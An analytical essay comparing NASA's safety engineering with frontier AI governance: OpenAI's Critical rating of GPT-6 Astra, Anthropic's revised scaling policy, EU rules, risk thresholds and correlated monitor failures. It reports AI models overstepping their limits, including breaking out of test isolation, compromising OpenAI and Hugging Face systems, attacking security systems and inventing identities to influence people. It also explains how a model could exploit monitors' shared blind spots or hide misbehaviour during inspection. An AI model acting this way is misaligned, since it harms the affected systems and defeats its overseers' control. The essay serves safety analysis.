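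### A full example: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

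| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding or decision | Effect on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may have Critical abilities | OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | The largest planned training run stays on hold |
| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Only a small group of testers will get its advanced cyber abilities at first |
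| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | Wider access begins, with stronger protections |

In August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level, but it treated that doubt as reason enough to tighten its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

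OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the final designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in its attacks. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

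These results are strong, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. Extending the result to many systems took some judgment. That judgment was cautious, since it led to stricter safeguards.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has separate classifiers meant to catch the remaining 8.5%, along with later detection and tighter limits for users it considers high-risk.

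For the second danger, OpenAI gave each model tasks that were extremely hard or impossible and checked whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not give the number of tests in its post. If there were 100, a model with a 3% chance of trying in each test would still have about a 5% chance of never trying in any of them.

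From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It gave no probability that all the safeguards would fail together or that Astra would contribute to severe harm. The requirement had some effect, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release by weeks. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided when the requirement had been met.

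Another weakness of the Critical rule is that it requires safeguards during development, but a company can confirm a dangerous ability only after some version of the model has it. OpenAI shortened this gap, but did not close it, by acting when it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger commitment on paper. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

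The pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

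Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep existing protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
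| A model could significantly help expert-backed teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | A similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers |
| A model has enough access and ability to sabotage important work | Report its abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
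| A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Keep and analyze records of all critical development work, and test the model's behavior systematically | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

None of these thresholds covers cyberattack capability, which delayed Astra. Williams and Freund note that the previous version kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and that Anthropic did not explain why it removed them.

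The new policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each kind of threat, a report must describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

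Outside review is required only if a report covers a model at the fourth threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusion. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a model at the fourth threshold and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an April revision clarified that the company may also consider pausing in other cases. The July text says it "would strongly consider" pausing in those cases, which leaves the decision open.

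### The case for and against the change

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. The second is that governments have acted slowly and put more weight on competitiveness and growth. The third is that one company may not be able to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

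These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold would burden a company, the company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because an awkward Risk Report will attract less attention than a broken pledge. Other companies may weaken their own commitments and leave out the new reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Even so, Williams and Freund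 became more positive as they studied the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

Anthropic had dealt with doubtful cases by applying the safeguards anyway, so the difficulty of measuring thresholds is not a strong reason to drop the pledge. The problem of impossible requirements is more serious. A company that promises to pause until it achieves something it can't achieve alone is promising to stop, and whether stopping would make the world safer depends on what competitors would do. Anthropic may be right about this, but its commercial interests favor the same answer, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

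Companies have a perverse incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI still declared Astra Critical. OpenAI lost weeks to that declaration and released the model two days after making it. A company might be less willing to make a declaration that could stop a release for years.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable.

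The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. Companies must apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they have dealt with the risk.

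So the Code requires a stopping rule but lets each company choose the level at which it stops. Anthropic's policy no longer has a general stopping rule. The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate".

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. These thresholds describe the severity of the harm, but the law does not state how likely that harm may be.

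No regulator or leading developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, though some have set limits on other quantities. In its August 2025 framework, the AI company xAI set a limit of 1 in 20 on how often its model may answer restricted questions about dangerous subjects. Engineers can measure that rate directly, but converting it into a risk of catastrophe would require estimating how many people would ask, what they would do with an answer, and how often they would succeed.

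### The proposal for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to connect the two kinds of limit in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk. For example, a threshold might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates became more reliable.

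In an invented example, a company decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage. It estimates that 50 groups will attempt such an attack each year, and that a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The model would then add about 5 percentage points, which is 50 times the limit. The company therefore makes this level of help to attackers a capability threshold, and requires any model that reaches it to have safeguards that stop 98% of the groups.

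The company can test the model and its safeguards without repeating the whole calculation. But if the safeguards actually stop only 90% of the groups, the added risk is 0.5 percentage points, five times the limit. An error in the number of groups also directly changes the result.

Companies have mostly adopted the proposal's capability levels without deriving them from a stated probability. OpenAI's 2025 framework and the EU Code both take this approach. In 2026, Anthropic instead replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for a strong argument. Under either approach, an outsider can't calculate how much risk the company has decided to accept.

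### How people estimate AI risk

Developers usually describe risk in words, in the system cards they publish with new models or in longer reports. In its October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called that risk very low but not completely negligible. Such a phrase can summarize a careful argument, but two readers may take it to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

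Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a numerical estimate. The company also acknowledges there that it had come to need more subjective assessments than it would like to rule out that a model had reached one of its earlier thresholds for automated AI research.

Researchers have also asked experts to estimate risks. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, under various assumptions about AI.

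| Assumption | Median expert estimate per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes a constant yearly risk. The study is useful mainly because it puts a danger and a safeguard on the same scale. If the experts are right, the safeguards remove over 90% of the extra risk. But no one can check these figures against a record of similar events, and a median doesn't show how much the individual answers differ.

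One part of the forecast was soon tested. Most participants did not expect an AI to match the virologists before 2030, but a test of OpenAI's o3 model suggested that it had done so by April 2025. Most participants therefore underestimated the speed of progress by more than four years. This does not show that the risk figures are wrong, because passing a written test is different from helping someone cause an epidemic.

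Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. One trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the others. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than double the success rate. Anthropic, which supported a wet-lab trial of this kind, says that stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

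The most ambitious estimates combine many small judgments in a model, much as NASA's engineers do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models, each of a different cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success, and the damage. Human experts and AI-simulated experts linked these quantities to scores on cybersecurity tests. The models produce a range of possible risks.

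The method makes assumptions visible, so a critic can change one and see how the estimate changes. Its weakest step is probably inferring an attacker's success from a test score, because there is little real-world data connecting the two. Simulated experts can supply more estimates with little effort, but they may share the human experts' mistakes if they learned from the same literature.

### Safety cases before training

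Both companies now put more weight on written arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include test results, fixed safeguards and risk estimates, and it should explain how they support the conclusion.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea earlier, to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can teach it to cheat if the scoring is poor.) OpenAI wants this documentation eventually to meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It does not expect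 to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power soon, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the technical guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, have their own models attack the sandboxes that contain training, and store records so that an agent can't alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

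Some of the proposed controls are fixed rules. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These rules don't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. But the managers with a veto all work for the developer, so the checks are all internal.

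In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the full proposal would be far better than current practice but might still not be enough. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could give safety cases a common standard if companies let it reject inadequate ones.

### Changes since October

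By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It also says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI can now stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, and that its autumn pause lasted 11 days after an agent got past its network controls.

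OpenAI then proposed limits that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want to cap how far AI can exceed human abilities and to raise the cap as safety methods improve. Before a model passed each set level, the company developing it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

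The proposed measure combines perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with other tests. This would give the industry a number for ability, but not for the chance of harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

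Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI's post. His company had also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies have slowed down without being legally required to, but each chose when to stop and when to start again.

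## What NASA's combination suggests for AI oversight

AI developers already have fixed requirements and risk estimates, but they don't connect the two as NASA does. Five of NASA's practices have plausible counterparts in AI: a minimum number of failures that a system must tolerate, a ban on counting emergency measures towards that minimum, a compulsory risk estimate that can't be the sole basis for a decision, exceptions signed by named officials, and new checks before each mission.

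Other writers have drawn lessons for AI from NASA, mostly from its accidents and its attitude to risk. *Safety AI the Challenger disaster*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, compares the pressure to launch Challenger to the race to train general-purpose models. The forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* recommends learning from Apollo's step-by-step testing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil risk engineer, compares NASA's 1-in-270 limit with estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

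*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) comes closest to NASA's failure rule. It applies the methods engineers use for aircraft controls to AI. Under those methods, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and the failure rate must also be acceptable. The AI counterparts below are inferences from NASA's rules, except where a named author makes the comparison.

### A minimum number of failures

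The AI equivalent of NASA's single-failure rule would require that no single safeguard failure could let a model cause a catastrophe. A developer would list the ways a model could cause one, switch off one safeguard at a time in a protected test, and check that the others still stop the model. An outsider could repeat the test without estimating how often any safeguard fails.

NASA's protection against an operator's mistake combined with a failure would also apply to AI. A developer would have to show that a wrongly configured test environment and one broken safeguard could not together lead to a catastrophe.

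Deciding what counts as a safeguard is harder. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one, but the model is also the source of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that company and national frameworks mostly reduced risk by adjusting the model, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They suggest adding a separate guard, which engineers can verify much more thoroughly than the model, to check the model's behavior as it runs. OpenAI's classifiers for Astra are closer to such a guard, but they are also learned systems and hard to verify.

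The safeguards also need to fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in a model's abilities and a developer's unwillingness to give up performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions would defeat several techniques at once. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety tests, so it doesn't measure how often real safeguards fail together.

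### Two monitors with a shared blind spot

Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors to check everything a model does, and each misses 5% of dangerous actions. If their misses have unrelated causes, both monitors will miss the same action in 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of dangerous actions.

Now suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses are common to both, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples. Both monitors then miss the same 1% of dangerous actions. Each also misses another 4% independently, and those misses overlap on about 0.16% of dangerous actions. Together the monitors miss about 1.16%, more than four times the rate if all their misses were independent.

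| Share of each monitor's misses common to all | Dangerous actions missed by two monitors | Dangerous actions missed by three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

This is the beta-factor model applied to monitors, and it leads to the same advice. If two monitors share 20% of their misses, adding a third monitor reduces the rate at which all miss the same problem by about 13%, while keeping two and halving that share reduces it by about 39%.

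Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. It warns that people may rely more on AI overseers just as those overseers become more likely to miss the same problems. Neither paper shows what share of misses a particular pair of monitors would have in common, but both suggest that a developer should not assume it is zero.

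NASA uses dissimilar redundancy to guard against common-cause failures. A human reviewer, or a fixed block on network connections, would probably share fewer blind spots with an AI monitor than a second AI monitor would. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should sometimes prioritize a technique that fails more often over a more reliable one, if it fails under different conditions from the other techniques.

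Even the 1.16% figure assumes that the model's choice of dangerous actions doesn't depend on which ones the monitors will miss. Hardware fits this assumption, because a valve doesn't time its failure to coincide with its backup's. A capable model might be able to choose actions that the monitors will miss. If it could always recognize the 1% of dangerous actions in the shared blind spot, it could take only those, and the monitors would never catch it. If only half of the actions it chose were in the blind spot, about half would still go undetected. In both cases, each monitor would still miss 5% of dangerous actions in a test that sampled them at random.

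A developer would therefore have to test the monitors against actions chosen deliberately to evade them. The measured miss rate would still understate the true one if the model were better at evading the monitors than the testers were. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the related point that limited human oversight may prevent harm in the average case but not in rare cases, particularly when conditions differ from those in training.

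A second safeguard still makes a dangerous action harder for such a model, especially if the two safeguards work differently. But the developer can no longer calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their miss rates, even with a standard allowance added for failures that share a cause.

### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems while the companies or their contractors were testing the models' hacking abilities. These incidents show how safeguards around AI can fail together.

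The best-documented incident happened in July, during OpenAI's internal tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

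Testers have a good reason to reduce safeguards in such a test, because they cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But this removes backups when the model is trying hardest to break into something. A single-failure rule would have required OpenAI to have another barrier outside the model that could stop an attack after the isolation failed.

A separate group of incidents involved the security-testing startup Irregular, an outside evaluator. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. The companies blamed a misconfiguration. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment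 connected to the internet. Irregular said the problem was not a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a closed environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that this OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have different models, staff and safety policies, but they relied on the same evaluator to keep their tests contained. This resembles NASA's example of dissimilar backups whose power cables run through one conduit. Because the companies shared an evaluator, the three disclosures should not count as three independent failures in an estimate of how often containment fails.

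The incidents are also evidence about the models' own restraint. Once the connection was open, models from all three companies compromised systems they had no permission to enter. They may have thought the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, restraint was a poor backup for containment, because the same mistake that opened the connection also made the models' instructions misleading.

Using an outside evaluator makes the test results more independent of the developer, but it creates a common cause of failure if most developers use the same one. Spreading the work among several evaluators would reduce this problem, though it would also give more organizations access to dangerous models. An easier remedy would be for the developer to check the evaluator's network settings before each test.

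Containment can also hold while a model does something it shouldn't. ComplexDiscovery reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm, and that no model had escaped its sandbox. A rule that only counted broken barriers would not cover this kind of behavior.

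### Emergency measures that do not count

NASA does not count emergency measures toward failure tolerance. In AI, the equivalent measures include shutting down a model that is already doing harm, canceling a user's access after an attack, and restoring damaged systems from backups. A developer could include these in its risk estimate but would still have to meet the minimum failure tolerance without them.

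Monitoring could fall on either side of this line. A monitor that holds each action until it has been checked can prevent the harm, while one that alerts a person afterwards is closer to a fire alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts would be fast enough if an attack took two hours to do lasting damage, but too slow if the model could copy a secret file in ten seconds. So a developer would need to know how fast each kind of harm develops before deciding whether a monitor counts.

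NASA counts an early return using normal systems toward failure tolerance. An AI developer might similarly count a pause that reliably takes effect before a dangerous action.

A spacecraft crew is safe once it has landed, but turning off a model may not make anyone safe. The model may already have sent messages, copied data or left a program running on someone else's computer. If another group has stolen a copy of the model, the developer can't turn that copy off. A shutdown can also do harm if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

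Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this problem for critical systems in general, which engineers try to design so that an error leads to a safe state, or at least to the smallest possible loss, from which people can recover. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI developers plan for recovery too, but acknowledge that some losses are permanent, such as the loss of secret information.

The case for NASA's exclusion is stronger in AI than in spaceflight. AI developers have no record comparable to the three successful Soyuz aborts of stopping dangerous models in time, and they often can't say what a safe state would be.

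### An estimate that is necessary but not sufficient

NASA requires a loss-of-crew estimate but does not accept it as proof of safety. AI developers could similarly be required to publish a risk estimate, with its uncertainty, alongside evidence about their safeguards.

AI companies already treat a risk estimate alone as insufficient, but their frameworks mostly lack a requirement to produce one in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance quantitatively. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. In December 2025, the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything close to a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after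 all safeguards. The engineer argues that a company claiming to have made the risk acceptable should be able to say how much remains.

AI developers, however, have little relevant failure data. As the MIRI piece points out, there is no track record of superintelligent machines to consult. Engineers also understand a spacecraft much better than anyone understands a large AI model. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, another forum post, says that reliable engineering usually depends on knowing what the product should do, what conditions it will face, and how the properties of its parts determine the performance of the whole. Frontier AI developers lack much of this knowledge.

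If Anyone Builds It's *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from a website that accompanies a book on extinction risk, argues more broadly that NASA and other serious projects know in detail what is happening inside their systems and investigate accidents thoroughly, while AI labs work in a fundamentally different way. The point about understanding is fair, but the one about investigations is weaker after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and two outside organizations published 91 pages of analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

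The contrast with NASA is also smaller for new vehicles: NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II because it had too little data. AI developers can run the same test thousands of times without destroying hardware, so they could estimate how often a monitor misses a particular kind of action far more precisely than NASA can estimate abort effectiveness. But they can't use such tests to learn how many people will attempt an attack, or what a more capable model will try.

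A reasonable counterpart to NASA's requirement would therefore have developers measure failure rates for individual safeguards and give a wide range for the chance of a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging how safe a system is separately from how confident the engineers are in that assessment. They expect confidence to be very low when it rests only on testing a model from the outside.

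### Exceptions with named signatories

Under the deep-space rules in Bayt, the official in charge of exploration systems must endorse every waiver. For waivers of the main technical requirements, the heads of safety, engineering and health must also agree, as must the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk to the crew.

An AI developer could keep a similar record. Each entry would name the requirement, the reason for missing it, the safeguards that remain, the person who accepted the risk, and the date the permission expires. The expiry date matters because NASA's 1983 waiver for the Shuttle's booster joints stayed in force while the evidence against the joints grew stronger. A hacking test run with reduced safeguards is an exception that belongs in this record. Listing the remaining safeguards might also make it obvious when only one is left.

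NASA's signatures mean more because someone represents the people at risk. Astronauts know that their work is dangerous and can refuse to fly, but most of the people an AI catastrophe could harm would have had no say in building the model. The engineer writing for MIRI makes the same comparison, noting that everyone involved in crewed spaceflight accepts the risk. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, has accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity.

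A company executive can't consent on the public's behalf, especially if the company profits from going ahead. The nearest equivalent to the Johnson director would be a public official with the power to refuse. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that what risk is tolerable is a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite the UK, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the regulator to publish how it decides what is tolerable.

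Koessler and colleagues give examples of other ways to protect people who can't easily agree to a risk. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Regulators can also consult the public before setting a limit. Both methods involve someone other than the company that wants to take the risk, though neither gives everyone a veto.

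### Repeated checks on the actual system

Before each crewed mission, NASA reviews whether the vehicle or the mission has changed in ways the certification does not cover. Bayt also requires program managers to keep evaluating anomalies after operations begin. For AI, this would mean retesting the safeguards after each significant change to the model, its tools or its surroundings.

A spacecraft usually changes in ways its engineers have planned, but a model changes continuously during training, and its developer may not know what it has learned. Because a safety check describes a slightly earlier version of the model, a developer would need to repeat checks at set intervals during training, as well as before release. A model can also become more dangerous without further training if a user gives it new tools or access to other systems. OpenAI's new reviews before internal use and before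 release cover two of the important moments but not the changes between them.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for frequent checks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behavior behind the attack emerged more than two months before it. In that time, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now plans regular automated security tests and better monitoring of its research systems.

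Checks help only if someone has a duty to act on what they find. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked the two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover most of the period when OpenAI could have prevented the attack. An outside investigation into why people did not act on the earlier signs would have been at least as useful for designing new checks.

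Some checks would be cheap. Suppose a company sets up 1,000 test environments a year and accidentally connects 1 in 200 of them, or five a year, to the internet. If an automatic check finds 95% of these mistakes before a model starts work, one open environment will get through every four years on average.

A safeguard that depends on the model's behavior is harder to check. The MIRI piece compares this with hidden failures in a refinery, such as a stuck emergency valve that nobody notices until it has to close. Developers can test whether a model misbehaves when given the chance in a simulation. But if they then train the model to pass that test, it may learn to conceal the behavior instead of giving it up. In the engineer's terms, training can turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Unlike a valve, a model might also recognize an inspection and behave differently because of it.

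### The case for numerical limits

Russell has proposed the strictest limit. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he says people would accept a risk of human extinction closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He thinks nothing AI executives or other experts have said suggests the actual risk is anywhere near that low. In a world of about eight billion people, his limit would still mean an average of 80 deaths a year.

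The MIRI piece makes a similar argument using the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientists, decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Even 5% is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer acknowledges that the survey concerned the whole field of AI, not one project in one year, and that the comparison ignores AI's possible benefits.

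When the gap is that large, even a very imprecise estimate can be useful. If an estimate is 16,000 times over the limit, it could be a hundred times too high and the project would still exceed the limit. Anyone who wanted to go ahead would have to defend either a far lower estimate or a far looser limit, and everyone else could see which one they were defending.

Koessler and colleagues add several practical arguments. A company that sets its risk limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common unit also makes dangers easier to compare. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. And a limit on risk doesn't commit a regulator to particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

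### The case for fixed rules without numbers

Most AI developers take this approach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common method in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's rule for Astra used such a threshold.

The best argument for fixed rules is that people can apply them now, while risk estimates are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit on risk also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Fixed rules can depend on facts that are much harder to dispute, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet or whether a second safeguard works when someone switches off the first.

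*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests a useful standard: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI would often fail this test today because experts disagree so widely. Some capability thresholds would fail too. OpenAI's, for example, refers to "many" critical systems, which evaluators could interpret differently.

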